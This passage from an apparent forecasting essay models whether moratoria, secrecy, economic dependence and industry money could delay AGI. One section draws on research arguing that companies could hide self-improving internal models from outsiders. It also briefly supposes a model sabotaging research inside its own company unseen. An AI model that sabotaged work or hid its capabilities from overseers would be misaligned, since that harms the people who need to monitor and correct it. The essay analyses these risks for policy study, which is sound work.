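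Counts of blocked projects look more dramatic. Data Center Watch found that 75 projects were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* (2026). But this count includes projects that were only delayed, and developers announce far more than they build. Rystad Energy expects only 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027–2030 to open in that period, so some of the projects that protesters defeated would have failed anyway.

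The restrictions may have more effect from 2028. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, a SemiAnalysis article, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) found that about three quarters of the capacity due in the top 20 states in 2027 was already under construction, but most of the 62 GW due nationally in 2028 was not. They called a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to American data centre construction.

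Higher costs may outlast the moratoria. From January, Virginia will require large data centres to sign 14-year contracts and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. That comes to up to $1.5 billion for a 1 GW site, which would deter a speculator with no customers. A leading AI company expects to spend tens of billions of dollars on the buildings and chips for such a site, so it is much less likely to give up.

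### From lost capacity to a later AGI

In Rystad Energy's scenario where pauses last another year, the United States would have 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, or 4% less. The consultancy expects about 25 GW of additions a year at that point, so the shortfall is equivalent to a delay of roughly three and a half months.

AI progress would fall behind by much less, because chips and algorithms also improve. At the 11-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues forecast, developers would make up a 4% shortfall in about six days. If growth had slowed to 4.5-fold a year by then, they would need ten days. Under the larger GLJ estimate, a shortfall of 13 GW out of about 150 GW at the end of 2028 would delay progress by about two weeks.

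A brake's effectiveness is the share of AI progress it stops while in force. A brake that delays progress by six days over the three years from 2027 to 2029 is about 0.5% effective. By the same method, even losing 45% of all American computing power would delay progress by only three months, if growth then continued at its old rate.

That proviso matters more than the amount of capacity lost. Suppose AGI is five years away at the current rate of growth in effective compute. If restrictions reduced annual growth in hardware spending from 2.5-fold to 2-fold, AGI would take five and a half years. If they kept spending flat, it would take eight.

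A small loss of capacity could lead to slower growth if investors respond by lending less or demanding higher returns. Two days after the election, the Nasdaq index was down more than 5% by midday, and an index of companies that rent out AI chips had fallen 12%. Freedom Bunker also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for data centre construction in 2027. This is a reason to watch investment plans as well as permits, although one bad week in the markets doesn't show that spending will fall.

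The calculations also assume that developers do nothing to replace lost capacity. They have several options:

- **Other states and countries.** A developer can move a blocked project to a state that wants it. Moving abroad usually takes longer, because the developer needs power, a cooperative government and, for some countries, an American licence to export the chips. If 10 GW is blocked and 60% of it moves, the eventual loss is 4 GW, though the part that moves will still open late.
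- **Existing sites.** Moratoria generally leave approved data centres alone. A company can fill these with newer chips, or take computing power from customers and give it to researchers.
- **Efficiency.** Goldman expected the United States to have 64 GW of capacity at the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026). Replacing the chips in a quarter of it with ones that do 50% more work per watt would add as much computing power as 8 GW of new data centres. But companies would have replaced many of those chips anyway, so only replacements made earlier than planned offset the loss.

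A restriction could still matter a great deal to one company. If a developer plans to train its next model at a single new site and the site opens a year late, the model may be a year late too. AGI would be delayed by that much only if no rival was close behind. A wider shortage would also slow algorithmic progress, so the delays given above would be underestimates.

In a forecast made at the end of 2026, these restrictions justify putting the arrival of AGI days or weeks later. Putting it more than six months later would require something much stronger, such as a national moratorium or a lasting fall in investment.

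### Regulation that reduces the demand for regulation

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model gives forecasters a reason to doubt that public pressure will keep growing until local bans lead to state laws and then a national moratorium. *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), in which he set out the model, found that when American defence spending rose, support for raising it further fell.

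People often tell pollsters whether they want more or less of a policy than they have now. In the model, that answer depends on a simple difference:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of regulation the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. If voters want a strictness of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the law provides 2, R is 4. A new law that raises P to 5 reduces R to 1, even if public opinion about AI stays the same.

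AI progress can then raise P*. If it raises P* by 1 point a year, R returns to 4 after three years. If progress is three times as fast, P* rises by 3 points a year and R returns to 4 after one year. In the model, bursts of regulation are therefore separated by quieter periods, which are shorter when AI improves faster.

Public demand for regulation adjusts to policy like a thermostat only if people notice the policy, and the policies they notice may not be the ones that slow AI. A ban on a data centre is easy to see, but its effect on AI progress is tiny. If voters think such bans have dealt with the industry, their demand for regulation will fall and AGI will arrive almost as soon as it would have without the bans. This fall in demand may be limited to people who object to noise or electricity bills, since those who fear superintelligence gain little from a ban in their own town.

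Under the model, loosening policy should also increase the demand for restrictions. In July 2025, the Trump administration lowered P by speeding up federal approval for data centres. Opposition grew sharply in the following months, but construction and electricity prices were also rising. In Wisconsin, the share of Democrats who thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 56% to 85% in four months, while the Republican share rose from 53% to 55%. The model alone doesn't explain why Democrats reacted to the same policies so much more strongly than Republicans, so party loyalty probably played a part.

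Abbott's pause in Texas could have satisfied voters before the election, but Hinojosa dismissed it as an election-year gesture, and the campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. Voters who doubted that the pause was real had no reason to want less regulation.

The Texas legislature's 2027 session will offer a better test. If Texas adopts strict rules and support for further restrictions then falls there, but not in similar states without new rules, forecasters should expect each visible restriction to make further ones less likely. If support keeps rising in Texas as well, the local bans of 2026 would look more like the start of a larger movement.

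## When the most capable systems are hidden from the public

Outsiders can see a data centre being built, but not a model that runs only on a company's own computers. People therefore react to visible capability, meaning what the public and officials know AI can do, which lags behind the best existing system. The trigger functions so far assumed that people react to the best system itself.

### How much a delay hides

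If capability rises by g points a year and people learn about it d years late, the best AI is g × d points ahead of the best one they know about. On the earlier scale, where AGI is 10 points away, a six-month delay makes this gap half a point if AGI will take 10 years and two and a half points if it will take 2 years.

The table applies this delay to the earlier exponential hazard by replacing c with c − g × d. It assumes that people react only to capability (p = 0) and that progress was equally fast in the six months before today.

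| Time until AGI | Points hidden by a six-month delay | Chance of a brake, no delay | Chance of a brake, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.5 | 72% | 67% |
| 5 years | 1 | 47% | 38% |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 22% | 11% |

The delay lowers the chance by 5 percentage points on the slowest path and by half on the fastest. Secrecy therefore widens the range of AGI dates, as dependence and competition do.

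The delay also makes Leicht's position harder to defend. Without a delay, faster progress made a brake more likely if the speed sensitivity p was above 1. With a delay, p must be above 1 + 0.3 × g × d, where 0.3 is the rate at which the hazard grows with capability. For a six-month delay, the threshold is 1.3 if capability grows by 2 points a year and 1.75 if it grows by 5. If people react only once they see AI pass c = 8, on the fastest path they would see this roughly five weeks after AGI had arrived.

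A fixed delay hides even more if progress accelerates. On Gan's accelerating path, where the second half of the scale takes only three months, a three-month delay would leave people thinking AI was halfway to AGI on the day AGI arrived.

Secrecy could also provoke a stronger backlash, because people may react more to six months of progress revealed in one day than to the same progress in small steps. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that rapid progress could push officials into hasty and overly broad restrictions. The formula leaves out this effect of secrecy because it assumes a constant delay. But the backlash can slow AI development before AGI only if the company reveals its progress early enough.

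### The case that runaway progress could stay hidden

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, makes the fullest argument that companies could keep their most capable systems from the public. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to its developer, and gives two reasons companies might increasingly prefer it. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest and most expensive staff, may be worth more to its developer than the revenue from selling it. Selling the best model also helps competitors catch up, which matters if the first company to reach AGI takes most of the profit.

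The internal model then helps to build a better one, which replaces it and speeds up the work again. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, which they assume now triples each year. If AI raised the yearly gain to 9-fold, a company could make a year's progress at the current rate in six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but a 9-fold gain equals two years of tripling, so the speed doubles. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold yearly gain, and a year's progress would take four months.

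Outsiders have been able to follow AI progress by using the products and by watching companies buy hardware. Neither would reveal a feedback loop in which unreleased models speed up progress by improving only their own software. Stix and colleagues conclude that such a loop might produce no warning shots that outsiders could see. In the scenario of *AI 2027*, a leading company also keeps its best models secret.

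The argument shows that hidden runaway progress is possible, but the report acknowledges that the evidence that companies had started moving toward it was weak in April 2025. One of the report's main examples was GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it. Another was Safe Superintelligence, which says superintelligence will be its only product, so the public may never see its earlier models. The loop would also be easier to spot if it needed more chips for experiments, because the company would have to buy them or divert them from customers.

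### Hidden models in 2026

More evidence is now available, because companies have published dates for several models that they used or tested before release.

| Model | Inside the company | Announcement | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before release | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | 7 April, after a leak on 26 March | None (selected partners only) |
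| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | By 7 August | Early September |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | In training from 28 August 2026 | 8 September | None when announced |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic held its first review of whether a model might damage the company's own systems, which took 24 hours. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced the model but offered it only for defensive work by organisations that maintain important software.

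In the same document, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, but attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI speeding up its own development. It judged that the model did not meet the company's threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. This is some evidence against a hidden runaway loop in early 2026, but it is a company's assessment of itself.

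OpenAI's mathematics model shows how quickly a public model can fall behind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model. But *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) said the company had been training a model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" since 28 August, six days before it began releasing Astra.

The public learned about the mathematics model only 11 days after its training began, because about 10,000 copies working together had produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* confirmed that the public could not use the model. The company's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It is unclear whether the two models are related. If they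 are, the public waited 11 weeks after the mathematics tests began for a version it could use.

However, an announcement does not fully reveal a model's abilities. Mathematicians can learn a great deal from a proof about fluids, but most voters can learn little from it about whether the model could do their jobs or break into a bank.

A company can also release a model while hiding some of its abilities. In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share an underlying model, but only verified organisations can use the Mythos version, which has fewer safeguards on hacking and biology. The public can therefore judge the model's writing and programming by using it, but must rely on the company and outside testers to learn about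 its most dangerous skills.

The delays between internal use and announcement in 2026 were short. A six-week delay, like the one for Mythos Preview, would lower the chance of a brake on the fastest path only from 22% to 19%. But if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimates, a six-week delay now hides as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then. The table probably also understates the typical delay, since it can include only models that companies have disclosed.

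### How hidden models come to light

Companies often want people to know about their best models, because an impressive result attracts customers, staff and investors. OpenAI said it published its proof partly to inform the world about the pace of progress. A company that would rather wait may not be able to. On 26 March, 12 days before the planned announcement, Fortune (2026) revealed Mythos using a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a model that represented a "step change".

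Incidents can expose hidden models too. The July breach of Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, which counts against the idea that hidden progress would give no warning shots. But that breach had an outside victim. If a model sabotaged research inside its own company, outsiders would learn about it only if the company or an employee told them.

Employees do disclose hidden systems, though sometimes too late to matter. Stix and colleagues cite a 2023 article in which an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the article appeared, the public could already use ChatGPT.

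Rivals may hear about a hidden advance before the public does. OpenAI began its mathematics project on 1 September, within a day of hearing rumours of a breakthrough. It later traced the rumours to an Anthropic employee and a university mathematician, and found that they exaggerated what the two had solved. Secrecy could therefore delay a public reaction without slowing the race between companies.

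Money is the main reason to doubt that secrecy could last. Leicht expects investors to demand proof that AI works in the real world, and he doubts a few secret military projects would persuade them. Stix and colleagues, however, expect companies to keep their models private once AI can replace researchers, because that would be more profitable than selling them.

Leicht is probably right about years of secrecy but less convincing about months. A company can sell last year's model while using this year's, as Anthropic did while it withheld Mythos Preview. Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about important changes to their plans, as Anthropic did with its training delay. But a company that reached AGI within a few months through automated research might not need to raise money again first.

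Data centres remain visible and show roughly how much computing power a company has, but not how it uses that power. If a company moved half its chips from serving customers to running automated researchers, the buildings would look the same. Customers might notice slower service or tighter limits, but growing demand could also cause these.

### What companies must report, and to whom

New laws make companies report some of what outsiders can't see. The American rules here apply to large developers of frontier models.

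| Rule | What the company reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries, normally quarterly, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Periodic non-public reports | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Notice that training has passed, or will pass, the compute threshold | European Commission |
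| EU Code of Practice | How it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models | The Commission's AI Office |

The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the code also requires them to explain why they decided to release a model. The paper finds that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use a model internally.

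These reports go to officials rather than voters, and they may give officials little information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information companies must disclose about internal deployment. One company could comply by submitting detailed measurements and another by submitting a few vague paragraphs. Drug companies face much stricter rules. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they must send the American drug regulator detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, long before a drug goes on sale.

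Quarterly reports would also arrive too late in the fastest scenarios. On Gan's accelerating path, AI could cover the second half of the distance to AGI in the three months between two reports.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose more, including:

- test scores for their internal models, at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first
- the share of computing power that internal models use
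- how long the models work without human direction
- how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews

The first two would help outsiders estimate d, and the others would show how far AI had taken over its own development. But Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly revealed that it had shifted a lot of computing power to internal use, its competitors might speed up their own automated research. More visibility can therefore increase both the demand to slow AI down and the competition that makes slowing down harder. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Chan and colleagues similarly propose that governments collect confidential figures, perhaps combined across the industry.

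### Officials who know before voters

Confidential reporting lets officials learn about hidden systems sooner than voters do. Some officials already find out early, since government organisations were among the outside groups that tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic.

How long secrecy delays regulation depends on who can impose it. A president who can act by executive order needs only informed officials. A town's vote on a data centre depends on what residents know. A national moratorium probably needs both informed officials and public pressure, so it would have to wait for whichever group learns about the systems later. Transparency laws that inform only regulators would do little to bring that moratorium forward.

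Officials who know about these models may also be unable or unwilling to slow their development. The people who test models usually have no power to stop them, and the confidentiality terms they accept in exchange for access can prevent them from warning voters. Officials with more power may see a model that can break into foreign computers as a reason to move faster. Briefing an official could therefore lower the hazard if they fear the model itself more, or raise it if they fear a rival country's version more.

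Forecasters outside the companies mostly see only the models that the public sees. If they treat the best public model as the best in existence, and the true frontier is six months ahead, AGI is six months closer than they think. That also leaves six fewer months for regulation or backlash to start slowing progress.

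## Economic dependence and industry influence as forces against restriction

Even voters and officials who know exactly what the best models can do may decide not to restrict AI because too much depends on it. Each advance deepens this dependence and gives AI companies more money to spend on politics.

### Why control gets harder with time

David Collingridge described the general problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While few people use a new technology, a society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse, because nobody can predict a technology's effects well enough to make the right decisions the first time.

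AI fits the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that an entrenched technology is hard to control, better than the first, that its harms are hard to foresee early on. Researchers warned of serious harm from AI long before most companies used it, so people were less ignorant of the risks than Collingridge assumed. But a warning persuades fewer people than an actual disaster, and the economy may come to depend on AI while people wait for proof of harm.

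*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how AI could also weaken the people who want to restrict it, even if no AI rebels. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, any company or country that still relies on people falls behind, so the replacement continues even if nobody wants the overall result. People could still vote or strike, but a strike would have little force if nobody needed the workers. Meanwhile, AI companies could use their wealth to influence the law.

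*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, focuses on the incentives of those in power and takes its name from the "resource curse". A government that lives off oil revenue doesn't need a productive population to tax, so it has less reason to pay for schools or give citizens a say. AI could provide a similar income. The comparison also suggests that this outcome can be avoided, since Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards.

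Both mechanisms depend on AI having already replaced a large share of workers. If most job losses come after AGI, these mechanisms will do little to prevent restrictions before then. They matter more for whether people could keep restrictions in place or impose them later.

Ordinary dependence can start much sooner, and its effect on a forecast varies with what makes it grow. If dependence halved the rate at which the hazard in the earlier model grows with capability, the hazard would reach 9% a year just before AGI instead of 40%. With AGI five years away, the chance of a brake before AGI would fall from 47% to 21%.

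The table compares this case with one in which dependence grows with years of use, because companies need time to reorganise around AI. Both cases give the same result on the five-year path.

| Time until AGI | Chance of a brake, no dependence | Dependence grows with capability | Dependence grows with years of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 72% | 37% | 18% |
| 5 years | 47% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 years | 22% | 9% | 15% |

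Economic dependence that takes years to build protects AI from restriction much more when progress is slow than when it is fast. But investors pay for data centres before the models that will use them exist. If progress is very fast, a great deal of money could therefore be at stake while few users depend on AI.

### How much the economy relied on AI in late 2026

According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth* compares the AI boom with the internet boom of the 1990s. American capital spending related to AI has grown by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020, compared with about 1.5% over a similar period in the internet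 boom. The recession that followed the internet boom was mild, although technology shares lost most of their value.

People often measure dependence on AI by its share of economic growth. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported that AI could be driving about a third of U.S. growth. Growth then accelerated to an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that the first official estimate showed investment in information processing equipment rising at a rate of 37.4%.

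But the United States imports much of this equipment. If a company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, the national accounts add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so GDP doesn't change. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

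Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* cites an estimate that AI equipment imports took 1.5 percentage points off American growth, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. That conclusion leaves out the growth that the same equipment added as investment. A halt to chip purchases would do less direct damage to American output than the "third of growth" figure suggests, and more of the loss would fall on Taiwan. A halt to construction would reduce American output more directly, because Americans build the data centres and power stations.

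If AI spending fell, other projects would also replace some of the lost activity. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that AI is drawing construction workers and equipment away from those projects, which could then use them again.

The same article gives a reason to expect wider damage through the stock market. Consumer spending grew at a rate of 3.8% in the third quarter, although total wages, after inflation, had risen only 0.6% over the year. The article attributes much of the difference to richer households spending their stock market gains. A moratorium that sent AI shares down could therefore hurt restaurants and shops that have nothing to do with AI.

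A few companies account for much of this risk. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value on one day in October after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors were worried about the cost of AI and its effect on Google's search business, though no government had restricted the companies. All but Microsoft had negative cash flow, and Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Companies that need outside funding are more exposed to a political shock than those that can fund all their spending from profit.

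Politicians can fear economic damage without having an accurate estimate of it. In November 2025, Trump's technology adviser David Sacks warned that a "reversal" on AI investment could cause a recession (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

Voters seem less worried about losing AI, and frequent use has not yet led most people to defend the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) cites Pew figures showing that 62% of American adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, while 58% were concerned that the government would not regulate it enough. By the November elections, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit.

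Revenue is a better sign that customers would miss AI, because they are paying for it. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the company's share prospectus. But revenue doesn't show how hard it would be for customers to go back to working without AI.

### Stopping new training without switching off old models

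A moratorium on training would let people keep using existing AI. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett discussed earlier) proposes an international ban on training above a set amount of computing power. Governments would gather the chips into monitored data centres, where companies could still run the models they already had. Firms could keep using AI for bookkeeping, and armies could keep using it to plan supplies. Barnett wants existing models to keep running partly because this would make the ban politically easier to adopt.

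His plan works this way only if existing models are safe enough to keep running and governments trust the monitoring. If governments don't trust it, they might have to disconnect the chips, and the moratorium would then cut off every user's access to those models.

Restricting AI progress would lose investors money, because many have bought chips in the hope of better models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic has promised since late 2025 to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. That is about six years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. thezvi puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which probably includes contracts Anthropic could still cancel.

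The prospectus also states that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A moratorium on training by all developers would not necessarily destroy most of that revenue, because customers choose the newest model for being better than the alternatives, and today's newest model would stay the newest. But if Anthropic alone stopped training, its customers could leave for a better product within months. A company can therefore oppose stopping alone and still accept a rule that stops everyone.

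A general moratorium would still hurt the leading companies, because competitors could catch up with them and cut prices. Yeni Şafak reports that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Suppose a developer earns $70 billion a year and owes $50 billion a year for computing power. If a moratorium halves prices and use grows by only 20%, the developer's revenue falls to $42 billion and it can't pay its suppliers.

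Anthropic similarly warns investors that slow growth could lead it to default, because its costs are largely fixed and its revenue depends on use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Google and Amazon would suffer too, since they own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models.

Investors, lenders, chipmakers and builders will therefore probably resist a training moratorium more strongly than people who use AI at work. There are fewer of them, but each has more to lose and more reason to lobby. A government could reduce their losses by slowing growth gradually or by taking over some of their contracts. Either would be cheaper early on, before the companies had signed as many contracts.

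### What the midterm money bought

The industry also tries to influence policy directly. In the 2026 midterms, two networks of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The figures below come from NDTV Profit.

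| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| New York primary of Alex Bores, who lost | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The totals are uncertain. Public First supplied its own figure, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found only $79 million of AI super PAC spending across all House and Senate races.

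Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates whose seats were safe in the general election. If 40 of its 48 candidates already had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight had even odds, 42 would win on average without any help. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

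The results of close races show little evidence that the spending worked. Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, lost his primary after Leading the Future attacked him. But his supporters at Public First had spent nearly twice as much, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The attack may have helped Bores at first, since he was far from the front-runner when Leading the Future targeted him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who doubted that the attack group had caused his defeat.

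Candidates backed by industry money don't always adopt the donors' views. Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity that might not mention AI, so the winners it backed had no promise to voters about AI to keep. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

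By autumn, some donors had lost enthusiasm. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested, and Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in the general election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

An industry that wants to prevent a law needs much less influence than campaigners who want to pass one. Suppose a bill must pass the House, pass the Senate and escape a veto, with a 70% chance at each stage. Its overall chance of becoming law is 34%. Lobbyists who halve the chance at any one stage cut the overall chance to 17%, while campaigners who make success at one stage certain raise it only to 49%. Access to a few senators in safe seats may therefore help the industry more than getting its preferred candidate elected in a close race,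 especially as most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.

Companies also do much to influence policy besides spending on elections. They employ lobbyists, give officials technical advice and pay for research. Peter Barnett adds that they could use their own AI to persuade the public, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. He expects companies to gain influence as they grow, but thinks this influence would be easier to reverse than society's dependence on AI.

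### Developers that ask for limits

The industry is divided over regulation. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI have each since proposed limits on the most capable models. A politician who votes for limits can now quote the heads of two leading companies, which makes it harder for opponents to call the idea ignorant or hostile to technology.

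But the two networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, both support some safeguards, and their main dispute is over when federal law should override state law. Neither is campaigning for a moratorium. AGI might not arrive much later if Public First got everything it wanted than if Leading the Future got everything it wanted.

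Anthropic also depends on further progress. thezvi reads its prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its own successors and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Its later decision to delay training by at least six weeks is a small exception. Anthropic could therefore plausibly support short delays that bind every company, but it is much less likely to support a halt lasting years, during which it would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power.

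### Leaded petrol and fossil fuels

The history of leaded petrol shows that a government can restrict a technology even after the economy has come to depend on it. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Several workers died making the additive in 1924, and its American producer suspended sales the next year, but resumed them after a government committee found no grounds for a ban. By 1970, almost all American petrol contained lead. The technology had become entrenched, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict, yet the US government began to phase lead out in the 1970s and banned it in fuel for road vehicles from 1996.

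Drivers depended on petrol but didn't need the lead in it, and refiners could make unleaded fuel at a modest extra cost, so people kept their cars. The industry was also divided. General Motors had helped create leaded petrol, but it had sold its share of the business and now wanted unleaded fuel because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust gases. The company that made the additive sued the government and lost.

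Fossil fuels have been much harder to restrict. They still provide roughly four fifths of the world's energy, more than three decades after governments signed the first global climate treaty. Oil companies lobbied against restrictions, but ordinary users resisted too. In 2018, the French government abandoned a rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests by drivers, many of whom had no other way to get to work. Governments could still restrict a fossil fuel where a substitute existed. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012, but it replaced coal mainly with gas and wind and closed its last coal power station in 2024.

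A ban on using AI at work would resemble the French fuel tax, because it would take away something people rely on. A training moratorium would be more like the removal of lead, because users would keep a working product and its makers, some of whom already favour limits, would bear much of the loss.

The comparison with lead is still too hopeful in two ways. A country that kept training AI through a moratorium might gain a military advantage, which no country got from keeping lead in its petrol. The United States also took more than 20 years to go from its first limits on lead to a full ban. At that pace, a government would probably finish restricting AI long after AGI had arrived, even on many of the slower forecasts.

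## Restraint as a choice in race and growth models

A trigger function gives the chance that people will slow AI down at each level of capability, but it doesn't explain why they would choose to. Game theorists and economists have tried to explain this with models in which a company, a state or a whole society weighs the benefits of moving faster against the risk of disaster and decides how cautious to be. The models identify conditions that strengthen or weaken restraint, and a forecaster could easily guess some of them wrong.

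### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

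A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice. If n teams compete and nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves, they all choose

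s = µ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e = 0.5, so the team gains half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs one point more risk, so it also loses half a point. The gain and the loss cancel out, and the team has no reason to cut further. If enmity falls to 0.5, the gain and the loss cancel out at complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

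The risk also depends on what the teams know. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with µ = 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. Knowledge of capability increases it, because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only if its rival is also weak and it takes few precautions, while a leader that can see a rival close behind has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead. More competitors usually increase the risk too. With enmity at 0.5 and no knowledge of capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%.

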